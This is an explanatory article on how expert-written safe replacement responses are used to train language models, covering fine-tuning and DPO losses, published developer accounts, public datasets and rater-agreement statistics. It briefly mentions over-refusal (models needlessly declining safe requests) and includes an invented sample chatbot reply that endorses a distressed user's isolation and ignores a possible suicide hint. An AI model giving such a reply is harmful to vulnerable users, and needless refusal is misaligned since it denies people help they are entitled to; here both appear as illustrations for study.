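# Expert-written safe responses in language model training: cost, agreement and bias

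## What a replacement response is and how a model learns from it

Large language models, the programs behind ChatGPT and other chatbots, sometimes give answers that could hurt the person reading them. One way to correct this is to have an expert write the answer the model should have given, called a replacement response, and then train the model on it. An expert (developers often say "subject matter expert") is someone with professional training in the relevant field, such as a clinician, a lawyer or a biologist. Crowdworkers and general annotators need no such training and work from the developer's instructions.

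Language models produce text in tokens, which are words, parts of words or punctuation marks. *Controlling Large Language Model Outputs* (Ji, Goldstein and Lohn, 2023) explains that a model calculates how probable each token is as the next one, picks one of the most likely, and repeats this until the answer is complete. Developers first train the model on a huge general body of text, much of it from the web, and then on smaller sets of examples chosen to shape its behaviour. Replacement responses are part of this later training, and they change the probabilities the model calculates rather than adding a rule for it to follow.

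The simplest replacement is often a refusal, which may be enough for a request for bomb-making instructions but doesn't help in other cases. *DistressBench* (Rein, Oathout and colleagues, 2026) tested 25 current models on 718 simulated conversations about suicide and self-harm, written by clinicians and crisis counsellors, and scored the replies against criteria that clinicians had set for each conversation. The median model met 94.5% of the criteria on avoiding harmful suggestions but only 46.0% of those on de-escalation, meaning concrete steps to reduce the person's distress. Experts can write the useful help that the models' replies often lacked.

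### From a flagged answer to a training record

In an invented example, a man writes to a chatbot, "I lost my job in March and I still leave the house every morning so my wife won't find out. I'm tired of pretending. I don't really see the point any more." The model answers, "That makes sense. Telling her now would only make things worse, so it's probably best to keep this to yourself." A keyword filter would miss the harm in this answer, which endorses the man's hopelessness, advises him to stay isolated, and ignores his last sentence, which may be about suicide.

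A reviewer reads the conversation and flags the answer. A psychologist under contract to the developer then receives the man's message, the model's answer and the developer's guidelines, and writes this:

> Keeping that up every day since March sounds exhausting and lonely. When you say you don't see the point any more, are you having thoughts of ending your life? You can answer plainly. I'd like to know how you are tonight before we talk about the job or your wife.

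Another psychologist with the same task might have written this instead:

> I'm sorry. That's a lot to carry alone. I'm an AI and can't judge how safe you are tonight, so I'd like you to talk to a person who can. In the United States, you can call or text 988 at any hour. If there's someone you trust, telling them even part of this could be a start.

One reply, here called the question reply, asks directly about suicide, gives no phone number and does not mention that the speaker is a machine. The other, the hotline reply, gives a number, says that the speaker is a machine and does not ask directly about suicide. A psychologist who asks first may reason that nobody can choose the right help before knowing the risk, and that a phone number in the opening message can feel like being turned away. One who gives the number first may reason that the man could close the window after a single reply,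 and that a program should not start a risk assessment it cannot act on. A hotline number also has to suit the user's region. *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety* (Mu, Helyar and colleagues, 2024) reports that some annotators at OpenAI favoured replies with a US suicide hotline, which would not have helped users elsewhere.

Published standards do not settle which text is better. *Between Help and Harm* (2025), an evaluation of how models handle mental health crises, uses a scale written by domain experts. To reach the top level, a reply must, among other things, check for immediate risk, give local crisis lines, ask about a crisis plan and follow up. Neither psychologist's text would reach that level. A third psychologist could come closer by merging the two, but the tired man would then get a longer message. Longer replies can also score higher on such scales because each added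 element is another chance to meet a criterion. Rein and colleagues found a correlation of 0.43 between length and score among replies to the same conversation.

Suppose the developer has only the question reply. A second person, perhaps another psychologist or a quality reviewer who compares it with the guidelines, checks and approves it. The reply then joins the training set as part of a record. *An Efficient and Modular Framework for Targeted Harm Mitigation in LLMS* (2026) uses a typical format with four fields: the prompt, the harmful response, the correction, and a label for the harm. What the model learns depends on which of these fields the training uses.

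### Learning the text word by word

In supervised fine-tuning the model learns to reproduce example responses. The training program shows it the man's message and then the replacement, token by token, and at each step measures how much probability the model gave to the token that the psychologist actually wrote. The quantity that training tries to make small, the loss, is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}}(\theta) = -\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

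Here $x$ is the prompt, $y$ is the replacement, split into $T$ tokens, $y_t$ is the token at position $t$, and $y_{<t}$ is all the tokens before it. The model's parameters, the billions of numbers that training adjusts, are written $\theta$, and $\pi_\theta(\dots)$ is the probability the model gives to the token. The negative logarithm of a probability is zero when the probability is 1 and grows without limit as the probability approaches zero, so the less likely a token is, the more it adds to the loss.

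The harmful answer and the psychologist's reply both start with "That", but the harmful answer continues with "makes" and the psychologist's reply with "sounds". If the model gives "sounds" a probability of 0.05, the token adds 3.0 to the loss. Once training has raised the probability to 0.60, it adds 0.5. Training also raises the probability of each later token in the psychologist's reply, which lowers the loss in the same way.

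Lambert (2025) notes in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that the loss is the same as in the first, general stage of training, except that the program masks the prompt so that the model learns to write the answer and not the user's message. In a long conversation, the developer also has to decide whether to mask the model's earlier turns. If those turns stay in the loss, the model learns from every uncorrected earlier answer as well as from the expert's correction.

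The loss formula does not include the harmful answer, so supervised fine-tuning could run on the replacement alone. The loss also counts every token in the same way. It does not separate the clinical core of the response, "are you having thoughts of ending your life", from one writer's taste in adjectives, "exhausting, and lonely", so the model learns both.

A small number of such texts can have a large effect. For *AnswerCarefully* (Suzuki, Katsumata and colleagues, 2025), contracted annotators rather than experts wrote risky questions in Japanese together with reference answers. The team added 1,464 of these pairs to the fine-tuning data of a 13-billion-parameter Japanese model, about one percent of the examples. On 336 held-out questions, the share of answers that GPT-4 judged unsafe fell from 44.5% to 27.4%. When the team included 16 copies of each pair, the share fell to 15.3%, and scores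 on a general test of usefulness did not drop. Repeating the pairs also gave more weight to any habits the annotators had.

### Learning from the contrast

The other use of the record is to form a preference pair, which consists of two responses to one prompt, one marked as chosen and the other as rejected. The replacement is chosen and the model's original, harmful answer is rejected. Pairs can also guard against over-refusal, which means declining a request that is safe to answer. In the safety data for *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025), the rejected response is an unsafe answer if the prompt is harmful and a needless refusal if the prompt is safe. Models, not experts, wrote both responses in those pairs.

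Developers can use the pairs to train a reward model, which is a language model altered to output a single number, or score, instead of text. Training adjusts it to score the chosen response higher than the rejected one. If $s(x, y)$ is the score of response $y$ to prompt $x$, and $y_c$ and $y_r$ are the chosen and rejected responses, the loss is $-\log \sigma(s(x, y_c) - s(x, y_r))$, where $\sigma$ is a function that turns any number into a probability. The chatbot then writes new answers, the reward model scores them, and further training makes the chatbot more likely to give high-scoring answers, usually with a penalty for moving too far from the original model. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) built OpenAI's InstructGPT this way, as described in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*. About 40 contractors wrote example answers and ranked outputs, and the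 team stated that the result reflected the stated preferences of those contractors and the researchers, not "human values" in general. A reward model also scores answers that no human has read. If the chosen responses in its training data nearly always contain a hotline number, it may learn to give higher scores to answers that include one, even in conversations where no expert would have done so.

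Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, showed that a developer can skip the separate reward model and train the chatbot on the pairs directly. For one pair, the loss of direct preference optimisation (DPO) is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}(\theta) = -\log \sigma\left(\beta\,[g(y_c) - g(y_r)]\right), \qquad g(y) = \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_0(y \mid x)}$$

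and training minimises its average over all pairs. The symbol $\pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ is now the probability that the model gives to a whole response, that is, the probabilities of its tokens multiplied together. The reference model, $\pi_0$, is a frozen copy of the chatbot from before this stage. The quantity $g(y_c)$ therefore measures how much likelier the replacement has become since training began, and $g(y_r)$ does the same for the harmful answer. The number $\beta$, which the developer sets, controls how closely the model stays to the reference: with a large $\beta$, a small shift in the probabilities is already enough to bring the loss down. Pairs that the model still orders wrongly produce the largest adjustments.

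At the start of training, the chatbot and its frozen copy are identical, so both values of $g$ are zero and the loss is 0.69. If $\beta$ is 0.1 and training raises $g$ for the psychologist's text to 5 and lowers it for the harmful answer to −5, the bracket is 10 and the loss falls to 0.31. But the bracket is also 10 if $g$ falls to −5 for the psychologist's text and to −15 for the harmful answer. The loss depends only on the gap between the two values, so the psychologist's text can become less likely even as the loss falls. Lambert reports that both probabilities often fall in practice, and that researchers suspect the lost probability goes to responses that appear nowhere in the training data. This is one reason to fine-tune on the replacement before using it in pairs. Rafailov and colleagues give similar advice for cases where no fine-tuned model is available, which is to fit the reference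 model to the chosen responses first.

DPO is still widely used. Lambert says it performs slightly worse than reinforcement learning in direct comparisons, but notes that leading models are still trained with it because it is simple. The popular DPO datasets are mostly synthetic, with a strong model rating the responses. The *LLM-jp-4 Technical Report* (2026) describes how a Japanese group had its models write several answers to each safety prompt and a judge model score them from 1 to 5. The highest-scoring answer became the chosen response and the lowest-scoring one became the rejected response. The group dropped any pair in which one response was more than 1.5 times as long as the other, because a model can otherwise learn from the difference in length instead of quality. This filter would have removed the pair with the question reply, which is more than twice as long as the harmful answer.

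A model learns from a pair whatever differs between the two texts. The pair doesn't show whether the reply that asks a question is better than the reply that gives a hotline, because an expert would prefer either one to the harmful answer. A developer who wants the model to prefer one of them has to ask an expert to choose between them.

### Four jobs for an expert

Developers ask experts to do more than write responses. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), for example, lists writing ideal responses and rating existing ones as separate tasks for its clinicians. These tasks differ in how much the expert influences what the model learns.

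An expert who writes a response decides everything in it, while one who edits starts from a model's draft. In *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta's general annotators chose the better of two responses and could then edit it, which gave three ranked texts with the edited one on top. Editing is usually less work than writing, but people can rewrite nearly every line of a draft and still keep its outline. In *DistressBench*, a model drafted most of the scoring criteria and the clinicians reworded 88.5% of them. The drafting instructions had called for a criterion on disclaimers (that the speaker is not a clinician or a substitute for one) in every conversation, and 669 of the 718 finished sets still contain one. Rein and colleagues warn against reading this as a clinical finding.

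Rating means judging an existing response by scoring it, picking the better of two, or marking which criteria it meets. Rafailov and colleagues observe that relative judgements are often easier to collect than expert demonstrations. A rater's influence is narrower than a writer's, because the best response in the set may be one that no expert would have written.

The remaining job is to write rules or a rubric (a written list of criteria or scales) for others to judge by. Mu and colleagues give a simplified rule for requests that a model should refuse. A short apology with a statement of inability earns 7 points, and the response loses one point for each fault, such as judgemental language. In their method, a model applies such rules to every answer during training. A single line about hotline numbers could therefore change all the responses a rule affects, most of which its writer never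 sees.

Most published figures on expert agreement come from experts rating responses, and applying them to writing requires further argument. Both psychologists in the example might rate both replies as safe, even though each would have written only one of them.

### When the text counts as ground truth

Ground truth is the label or text that training or evaluation treats as correct. The term fits the maximum dose of a drug well enough, since any competent pharmacist would look up the same figure. The man's message has no single right answer, but supervised fine-tuning cannot represent that. At each position the psychologist's token is the target, and any probability the model gives to another token raises the loss, even if a colleague would have used that token.

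A developer who calls the question reply ground truth is claiming that another qualified expert, on reading the text, would accept it as a good answer, even if they would have worded it differently. If many experts would not, the model is learning one clinician's priorities, and the developer is recording them as safety. The second person's check tests this claim on only one other person, and often it tests something else. In *DistressBench*, the human reviewers checked whether each criterion covered a single behaviour, whether the weights were sensible and whether the scenario was realistic. A better test is to show the same text to several experts independently and measure how often their verdicts match.

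A preference pair assumes only that other experts would rank the replacement above the harmful answer, and in the example nearly all of them surely would. This assumption is easier to defend, but the model still learns from every other difference between the two texts.

Some disagreements come from how the question is worded. Rein and colleagues found that their clinicians disagreed most about whether a reply had recognised the user's distress. A criterion such as "identifies that this could be a suicide attempt" could reasonably mean either that the reply must state the danger or that it may simply act on it, and the guidelines did not specify which. The hotline reply acts on the danger without naming it, so it would fail on the first reading and pass on the second. Clearer instructions could fix that ambiguity, but experts could still disagree about whether a question or a phone number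 should come first. The developer could settle this by choosing an order and telling the experts to follow it, but the text would then reflect the developer's policy more than clinical consensus.

Suzuki and colleagues claim less for their reference answers, which they offer as a starting point for others to modify, not as "the right response". They still found the answers useful for grading. When GPT-4 could see the reference answer, the correlation between its safety scores and the average of three human annotators' scores rose from 0.51 to 0.67. But if a developer uses one expert's text both to train a model and to grade it, the model will score well for copying that expert's habits, whether or not a second expert would share them.

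## Published accounts of experts writing safe responses

In October 2025 OpenAI announced that it had changed how ChatGPT answers people in distress, with help from more than 170 clinicians. They were psychiatrists, psychologists and primary care practitioners from its Global Physician Network, a pool of nearly 300 people who have practised in 60 countries. Each clinician did at least one of four things: write ideal responses to mental health prompts, analyse the model's responses, rate the safety of responses from different models, or give general advice. OpenAI doesn't say how many of them wrote responses, and some may have written none. It also doesn't say how many responses they produced, or whether it used them for fine-tuning, in preference pairs or only in its guidelines.

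### OpenAI's clinicians

OpenAI discloses more about the instructions. Its staff keep detailed guides, called taxonomies, that describe each kind of sensitive conversation and what good and bad answers look like. Outside mental health and safety experts review the definitions. The taxonomies cover psychosis, mania and other severe symptoms; suicide and self-harm; and emotional reliance, an attachment to the chatbot at the expense of relationships with other people or the user's own wellbeing. OpenAI uses them to train the model and then to score it.

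The announcement includes two sample answers. In one, a user prefers talking to AI over talking to real people, and the model replies that it is there to add to what people give, not to replace them. In the other, a frightened user believes that aircraft are stealing their thoughts. The model says flatly that no outside force can do this, offers five steps for calming down, and suggests talking to a professional, a friend or a doctor, with the 988 number for users in the United States. How directly to contradict a delusion is a matter of clinical judgement, but OpenAI does not say who decided that the model should be this direct, or whether a clinician wrote either sample.

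OpenAI measured the change in three ways:

| Area | Fall in undesired responses compared with GPT-4o, as judged by clinicians | Share of responses that complied in automated tests, old GPT-5 to new GPT-5 | Estimated fall in non-compliant responses in live traffic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis, mania and other severe symptoms | 39% (677 responses) | 27% to 92% | 65% |
| Suicide and self-harm | 52% (630 responses) | 77% to 91% | 65% |
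| Emotional reliance | 42% (507 responses) | 50% to 97% | about 80% |

Only the clinicians' ratings here come from people with professional training. All the conversations they judged were difficult, and the percentages are relative. OpenAI gives no starting rates, so a fall of 39% could mean that undesired responses went from 50 in 100 to about 30, or from 10 in 100 to about 6.

The comparison is also with GPT-4o, an older model that differed from GPT-5 in far more than the October update, so the clinicians' figures mix the effect of a new model with the effect of the update. The other two measures isolate the update. According to OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT‑5 System Card* (2025), the update went live on 3 October, and the tests compare it with the version of 15 August. But those measures show how well the model follows OpenAI's own taxonomies, and a program scored the tests. Only about 0.15%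 of weekly users have conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent, and OpenAI warns that with events this rare, small changes in method can change the live figures a lot.

So none of the figures measures how much the clinicians' writing contributed. To measure this, a developer could train two copies of a model, one with the clinicians' texts and one without, and ask clinicians who wrote none of the texts to rate both. OpenAI reports no such trial. It also does not say whether the writers and raters were different people, so some clinicians may have rated a model trained on their own answers.

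OpenAI also measured how often its clinicians agreed on whether a response was desirable, and got figures between 71% and 77%. These figures cover rating responses, not writing them, and are not corrected for chance agreement. For comparison, Ouyang and colleagues found that the contractors who trained InstructGPT agreed with each other 72.6% of the time, and that a separate group who had taken no screening test agreed 77.3% of the time. The clinicians' agreement was therefore not unusually high, although the tasks were different because the contractors were choosing between answers to mostly everyday prompts.

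Chance can account for much of a raw agreement rate. In *From Clinical Judgment to Checkable Rules* (2026), two clinicians on the research team rated the same 94 items from chatbot conversations. On a criterion about crisis resources, they agreed on 80 items (85%), but Cohen's kappa was 0.59. Kappa corrects for chance and is 0 when raters agree only as often as chance would produce and 1 when they always agree. When they sorted the items into seven categories, they agreed on 81 and kappa was 0.79, because two people seldom pick the same one of seven categories by chance.

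OpenAI's clinicians chose between only two verdicts. If they would have agreed about 64% of the time by chance, as the crisis-resources figures imply, then their agreement rate of 71% to 77% corresponds to a kappa of roughly 0.2 to 0.37. OpenAI calls the reliability "fair", a common label for kappas between 0.21 and 0.40, but it publishes no kappa and may have used the word loosely.

The finding that GPT-5 did better holds despite this much disagreement, because random differences between raters affect both models. The disagreement matters more when a text is used in training as the correct answer. Based on OpenAI's figures, a second clinician would reach a different verdict on about one model response in four. Clinicians would probably disagree less about a response that a colleague had written carefully, because models give many borderline answers to difficult prompts. OpenAI has published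 no agreement figure for the texts its clinicians wrote, so this is a guess.

Eight months later, OpenAI's *Improving health intelligence in ChatGPT* (2026) described the network's work almost entirely as reviewing rather than writing. It reported that the physicians, by then more than 260 in 26 specialties, had reviewed over 700,000 model responses, an average of about 2,700 each. They note where a response misses context, sounds too confident or should send someone to a doctor, and OpenAI turns their comments into rubrics. The reviews cover all kinds of health questions, including lab results and insurance, so only some concern harmful answers. The only full responses that OpenAI mentions physicians writing were for comparison with the models' own.

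Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, describes a smaller role for experts. *Protecting well being of users*, a post with test results from November 2025, explains that Anthropic trains Claude by rewarding appropriate answers. The company decides what is appropriate using human preference data and data it generates from its own ideas about Claude's character. In-house experts "help inform" how Claude should behave in sensitive conversations, but the post does not mention experts writing responses. Anthropic also takes advice from ThroughLine, which runs a network of crisis helplines, and from the International Association for Suicide Prevention, which brings together clinicians, researchers and people who have been suicidal. A separate Anthropic protocol on suicide and self-harm refers to in-house expertise and outside consultation in equally general terms.

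Yet Anthropic reports a gain about as large as OpenAI's. In its tests of longer conversations about suicide and self-harm, Claude Opus 4.5 responded appropriately in 86% of scenarios, up from 56% for Opus 4.1, so the share of inappropriate responses fell by about two-thirds. The tests differ from OpenAI's, the two Claude models differ in many ways, and experts at Anthropic may have written responses that the post doesn't mention. Still, OpenAI's results alone don't show that a model needs expert-written answers to improve this much.

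### From writing to comparing

Developers had already moved general annotators from writing responses to judging them. For InstructGPT, Ouyang and colleagues used written answers (demonstrations) for about 13,000 prompts and rankings for about 33,000. They chose contractors who did well on a test of sensitivity to different groups' preferences and skill at spotting harmful outputs, gave them detailed instructions and answered their questions in a shared chat room. When a user asked for something harmful, the contractors were to put helpfulness first when producing training data and harmlessness first only in the final evaluation. The demonstrations were therefore not safe responses of the kind OpenAI's clinicians later wrote. Ranking also produced more data, since a contractor who ranked nine responses to one prompt gave the team 36 comparisons instead of a single written answer.

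Meta moved from written answers to comparisons more abruptly. *Llama 2* (2023) reports that trained annotators, whom it does not describe as specialists, wrote prompts that might provoke an unsafe answer and then wrote the safe answer themselves. The topics included medical, legal and financial advice. The guidelines told annotators to address any immediate danger first, then explain the risks, then add further information if possible. After "only a few thousand" of these demonstrations, Meta switched its safety work entirely to comparisons, because the model's safe answers were often more detailed than what the average annotator wrote. The researchers also compared 180 human-written examples from the general training data with answers from the fine-tuned model, and found the model's answers often competitive. Meta stopped at 27,540 written examples and collected more than 1.4 million comparisons.

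*Llama 2* gives other reasons for having people compare answers rather than write them. Comparing proved effective for its cost and time. A model trained on written answers also learns from the careless ones, and it can't become a better writer than the best annotator. People can often recognise a good answer that they could not have written.

These reasons are weaker when the writer is an expert. A more detailed answer is not always a safer one, and a psychologist may know something about talking to a suicidal person that neither the model nor the average annotator does. Comparing responses also works less well when both are unsafe, as they were in 35% of Meta's safety comparisons for *Llama 2*. The annotator could only pick the less bad response, which training then treated as the chosen one. Someone who writes or edits can supply the missing safe answer. Current models write safe answers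 far more reliably than early versions of Llama 2 did, so these pairs should be rarer now. But the models' low de-escalation scores in DistressBench suggest that, for some prompts, every candidate will still lack something clinicians want.

A model can also do the rewriting. In *PAIR-SAFE* (2026), one model checked another's replies to people seeking mental health support and prompted revisions. Sixty mental health professionals rated both the original and revised replies. They scored the revised replies about 0.7 standard deviations higher for safety, a fairly large difference, and about 0.6 higher for how easily the user could act on them. The professionals wrote none of the text, so the study doesn't show how either version would compare with a professional's own reply.

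### Datasets that outsiders can read

OpenAI and Meta have kept nearly all of their written responses private, but some academic groups have published theirs. An early example, *CONAN* (Chung, Kuzmenko and colleagues, 2019), contains replies to anti-Muslim hate speech written by operators from three non-governmental organisations (NGOs) in Britain, France and Italy. The NGOs had trained these operators to answer hateful posts online. Their task was much the same as correcting a language model, since they read a harmful text and wrote a safe response to it.

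NGO trainers first wrote around 50 typical hateful statements in each language. At least 111 operators then replied to these, or to statements they made up themselves, and produced 4,078 pairs in nine sessions. A reply took about eight minutes on average, although most were only 14 to 21 words long. Sessions lasted three hours because operators in a pilot were too tired to write well after that. In their guidelines, the NGOs told operators to avoid abuse, think about the effect they wanted, use credible evidence and be careful with sarcasm. The researchers also told them to follow their intuition and not overthink, because they wanted many different replies rather than a few perfect ones.

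Each hateful statement in English has about nine replies on average, and each one in French has about 34. Operators most often replied with facts, but they also asked questions, pointed out hypocrisy, denounced the statement or made a joke. One answered the claim that every Muslim is a potential terrorist by noting that every Muslim is also a potential peacemaker, doctor or philanthropist. A dataset like this treats many answers to one statement as acceptable, which is more accurate for a message such as the jobless man's than storing one reply as the ground truth.

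Two non-expert annotators per language labelled this project's replies by type, such as humour or an accusation of hypocrisy, and reached a kappa of 0.55. That figure measures agreement on the labels, not whether the operators approved of each other's replies. In a small experiment closer to that question, Chung and colleagues showed three annotators 230 pairs by four men and four women of similar age and asked whether they would definitely use each reply. Although the writers had common guidelines, the annotators said yes 47% of the time when they shared the writer's gender and 32% of the time when they did not. With so few people involved, the gap could come from individual taste as much as from gender.

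Researchers soon looked for ways to reduce how much the operators had to write. In *Generating Counter Narratives against Online Hate Speech* (2020), NGO operators checked and edited replies that had already passed a filter, instead of writing each one from scratch.

Two datasets from the Vector Institute in Toronto are closer to current practice, because the researchers trained language models on them. *Safe and Responsible Large Language Model* (Raza, Bamgbose and colleagues, 2024) describes the one used for SR-LLM. It has 20,000 passages from news and social media, about half of them unsafe, and a team wrote a harmless version of each unsafe one. The researchers credit these versions to "subject matter experts", but only five of the 15 volunteers were experts, in fields such as computer science, psychology and statistics. The rest were students working under them. A statistician has no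 particular training in how stereotypes harm people, so few of the team were experts in the harm they were correcting.

The guidelines defined bias, toxicity, stereotyping and harm, gave an example of each, and asked annotators to keep the intent of the original, which is not always possible. One example is a claim that violence is justified. The suggested safe version recommends peaceful protest and dialogue, which reverses the message. In another, the claim that millennials are too sensitive and don't understand real work becomes a "perception" that they have different work ethics, so the stereotype remains, in politer words. The researchers also show a training example in which someone complains that a film was a waste of time. The target response thanks them for the feedback and offers to recommend other films. The complaint contained nothing harmful, and the response answers it instead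 of rewriting it. A model that trains on such an example learns to soften ordinary criticism.

Raza and colleagues report a chance-corrected agreement (Fleiss' kappa) of 0.78 for the safe versions. (For the harm labels, they give 0.62 to 0.74 in the main text and 0.70 to 0.78 in the appendix.) The 0.78 is hard to interpret because Fleiss' kappa compares choices among fixed categories, and people who each wrote their own version would almost never produce the same text. The team settled the final versions by majority vote and let experts decide disputed cases, so the annotators were probably voting on versions that already existed. If so, 0.78 measures how much they agreed when rating versions, not when writing them.

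The training added little to what the model could already do. The team fine-tuned the smallest chat version of Llama 2 on the pairs and compared it with the unchanged model working from a prompt. The original passages in their test set scored 57.8 for toxicity on Perspective, an automatic scorer. The unchanged model's rewrites scored 6.05 and the fine-tuned model's 6.01, so nearly all of the drop came from asking a model with existing safety training to rewrite the text. On two outside datasets, the fine-tuned model did slightly worse. On a second scorer, from OpenAI, it did slightly better on all three sets, for example 5.9 against 7.2 on the team's own. The clearest benefit was on a test of gender stereotypes, where the score moved from 65.3 to 58.5 (50 is neutral), but the score for religious stereotypes hardly moved.

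In *MBIAS* (Raza, Raval and Chatrath, 2024), GPT-4 rather than a person drafted a safe version of each of 8,500 texts. Twelve volunteers, three of them experts, then corrected the drafts where they saw a problem. The guidelines were similar, and a majority vote settled disagreements. The paper reports neither an agreement figure nor the number of drafts the volunteers changed, so the human contribution to this ground truth could be anything from a few words to a thorough revision.

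They then fine-tuned a small model from the French company Mistral on thousands of pairs and had a language model judge the results. The judge found bias in 32.2% of the original texts, 17.4% of the volunteer-approved safe versions that served as ground truth, and 9.5% of the fine-tuned model's rewrites. The same Mistral model without fine-tuning, given two examples in its prompt, did better still, with bias in 6.6% of its rewrites. Toxicity followed the same order.

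The judge may have wrongly marked some texts as biased, since a text can mention a stereotype without endorsing it. The fine-tuned model also scored higher than the unchanged one for keeping the information in the original (88.5% against 82.3%), and a rewrite that keeps more of a biased text has more chances to keep the bias. Still, the human-checked data did not improve results on the measures the project targeted.

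### What self-reported accounts can show

A developer's own account is fairly good evidence of the procedure it followed. OpenAI has little reason to invent the four roles or the taxonomies, and many people inside and outside the company could contradict a false account. The account is weaker evidence that the procedure worked, because OpenAI chose the conversations, the comparison model and the definition of an undesired response. Raza and colleagues state in their abstract that SR-LLM reduces bias more than prompting does. Their paper includes the full results, so readers can see how small the advantage is and where it disappears. OpenAI's announcement gives percentage reductions but not the underlying rates, so outsiders cannot check its claims in the same way.

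Outsiders also cannot compare one company's figures with another's. Partnership on AI (2026), a non-profit coalition that includes AI companies, observes that the industry has not agreed on many questions about how chatbots should handle suicide and self-harm. OpenAI's "undesired" and Anthropic's "appropriate" therefore each refer to a standard the company chose for itself.

Outside tests find problems that accounts of ideal responses tend to miss. *SAFE-Teen* (2026), by researchers at Stanford University and the model evaluation company Vals AI, scored 32,555 simulated conversations between teenagers and 18 chatbots on 22 safety criteria. When the teenager pushed back on an answer, failures to keep to safe limits on diagnosis, medication and substance misuse rose by 10 to 12 percentage points. This happened with more than 80% of the chatbots when they had no special instructions about teenage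 users.

A replacement response usually answers one message, and the model may follow its example for only one turn. Anthropic's results fit this pattern, since Opus 4.5 scored 98.6% on single messages that involved clear risk and 86% on longer conversations. OpenAI, however, reports more than 95% reliability in long conversations it chose for their difficulty. Some of the tests used simulated teenagers instead of real users, and the three sets of tests differ too much to say who is right.

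Outside tests still can't show which part of the training caused a success or a failure. Developers would have to publish some of the prompts, the experts' responses and the raters' individual verdicts to make that clear. Any clinician could then judge whether the answers the model learned from were acceptable, as anyone can already do with the replies Chung and colleagues collected.

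## What theory says about agreement and about training on divided experts

If developers published each expert's verdicts, outsiders could calculate how much the experts agree. The result would depend on the statistic they chose, because different statistics can give figures as far apart as 0.38 and 0.74 for the same verdicts.

### Agreement between raters

The simplest statistic is raw agreement, the share of cases in which two raters give the same verdict. Suppose two psychologists each mark the same 100 chatbot responses as acceptable or unacceptable, and their verdicts match on 74. That is the middle of the range OpenAI reported for its clinicians (71% to 77%). Cohen's kappa corrects that figure for chance. The formula, as *Inter-Coder Agreement in One-to-Many Classification* gives it, is

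$$\kappa = \frac{P_o - P_e}{1 - P_e}$$

where $P_o$ is the raw agreement and $P_e$ is the agreement that chance alone would produce, given how often each rater approves.

With a raw agreement of 74%, kappa depends on how often the psychologists approve responses. If each approves half, they would both approve 25% and both reject 25% by chance, so $P_e$ is 0.50 and kappa is 0.24/0.50, or 0.48. If each approves 70%, $P_e$ is 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.58, and kappa falls to 0.16/0.42, or 0.38. If each approves 85%, $P_e$ is 0.745, so the raw agreement is slightly lower than expected by chance.

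Radiologists know this effect well, because most scans show no disease. Geijer, Båth and Wessman (2025), in *Some common statistical methods for assessing rater agreement in radiological studies*, describe it as the kappa paradox: raters can agree on nearly everything and still get a low kappa if they give nearly every case the same verdict. The paper also describes an alternative, Gwet's AC1, which estimates chance agreement differently. In the example, AC1 is 0.48 when the psychologists approve half the responses, the same as kappa, but 0.55 when they approve 70%. As the approval rate moves away from half, kappa falls and AC1 rises, even though the raters agree just as often. To interpret a figure for "chance-corrected agreement", a reader needs to know which statistic was used and how many responses the raters approved.

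Krippendorff's alpha starts from disagreement instead:

$$\alpha = 1 - \frac{D_o}{D_e}$$

Here $D_o$ is the observed disagreement and $D_e$ is the disagreement expected if all the verdicts were shuffled at random. Alpha is 1 for perfect agreement, 0 for agreement at chance level, and negative if the raters disagree more than they would by chance. It works for any number of raters and for scales as well as categories, so on a five-point scale it can count a 1 against a 5 as a larger disagreement than a 4 against a 5.

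Alpha and kappa are nearly equal when two raters are equally strict, but differ when one is stricter. Suppose one psychologist approves 83 responses, and the other approves 57 of those 83 and no others. They still agree on 74. Alpha is 0.38, as before, but kappa rises to 0.43 because it calculates chance agreement from each rater's own approval rate.

Alpha also suits panels in which each expert rates only some of the responses. In *Measuring inter-rater reliability for nominal data*, Zapf, Castell and colleagues (2016) simulated three sets of ratings and deleted half of each at random. Alpha stayed within 1% of its true value. Fleiss' kappa, which has to drop every item with a missing rating, was 24% to 26% too low.

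For scores on a scale, researchers often use the intraclass correlation (ICC), the share of the variation in ratings that comes from real differences between the responses:

$$\text{ICC} = \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{responses}}}{\sigma^2_{\text{responses}} + \sigma^2_{\text{raters}} + \sigma^2_{\text{rest}}}$$

Each $\sigma^2$ is a variance. The rater variance reflects that some people give higher scores than others overall, and "rest" covers everything else, including different reactions to a particular response. If the three variances are 0.50, 0.25 and 0.50, the ICC is 0.40. A "consistency" version leaves out the rater variance, which gives 0.50. Liljequist, Elfving and Skavberg Roaldsen (2019), in *Intraclass correlation*, recommend calculating the versions side by side, because a gap between them shows that some raters are systematically harsher.

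These values describe a single rater. If $\rho$ is the ICC for one rater, the Spearman-Brown formula gives the reliability of an average of $k$ raters:

$$\rho_k = \frac{k\rho}{1 + (k-1)\rho}$$

When $\rho$ is 0.40, an average of three raters has a reliability of 0.67 and an average of ten has 0.87. When $\rho$ is 0.20, reaching 0.80 takes 16 raters. A study can therefore report high reliability for its averaged scores even though any two of its experts agree poorly. The single-rater value matters more for replacement responses, since one person usually writes the text. A reliable average can also hide a split in the profession. If half the profession would give a response 1 and the other half 5, a large enough panel will reliably produce an average of 3 even though no expert gave that score.

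Researchers usually translate the figures into words, with cut-offs such as these:

| Statistic | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cohen's kappa | 0.40 or less | 0.41 to 0.60 | 0.61 to 0.80 "substantial", above 0.80 "almost perfect" |
| Krippendorff's alpha | 0.67 or less | 0.68 to 0.79 | 0.80 or more |
| ICC | below 0.50 | 0.50 to 0.75 | 0.75 to 0.90 "good", above 0.90 "excellent" |

*Validating Automated Sentiment Analysis of Online Cognitive Behavioral Therapy Patient Texts* uses the bands for kappa and the ICC, and *Annotated tweet data of mixed Wolof-French for detecting obnoxious messages* uses those for alpha. *Literature review of stroke assessment for upper-extremity physical function* traces the ICC bands to a guideline by Koo and Li. The bands are conventions, and not everyone uses the same ones. *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (Jafari, Rust and colleagues,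 2026) takes 0.40 as the lowest acceptable ICC. Its three psychiatrists did not reach that level when rating chatbot responses.

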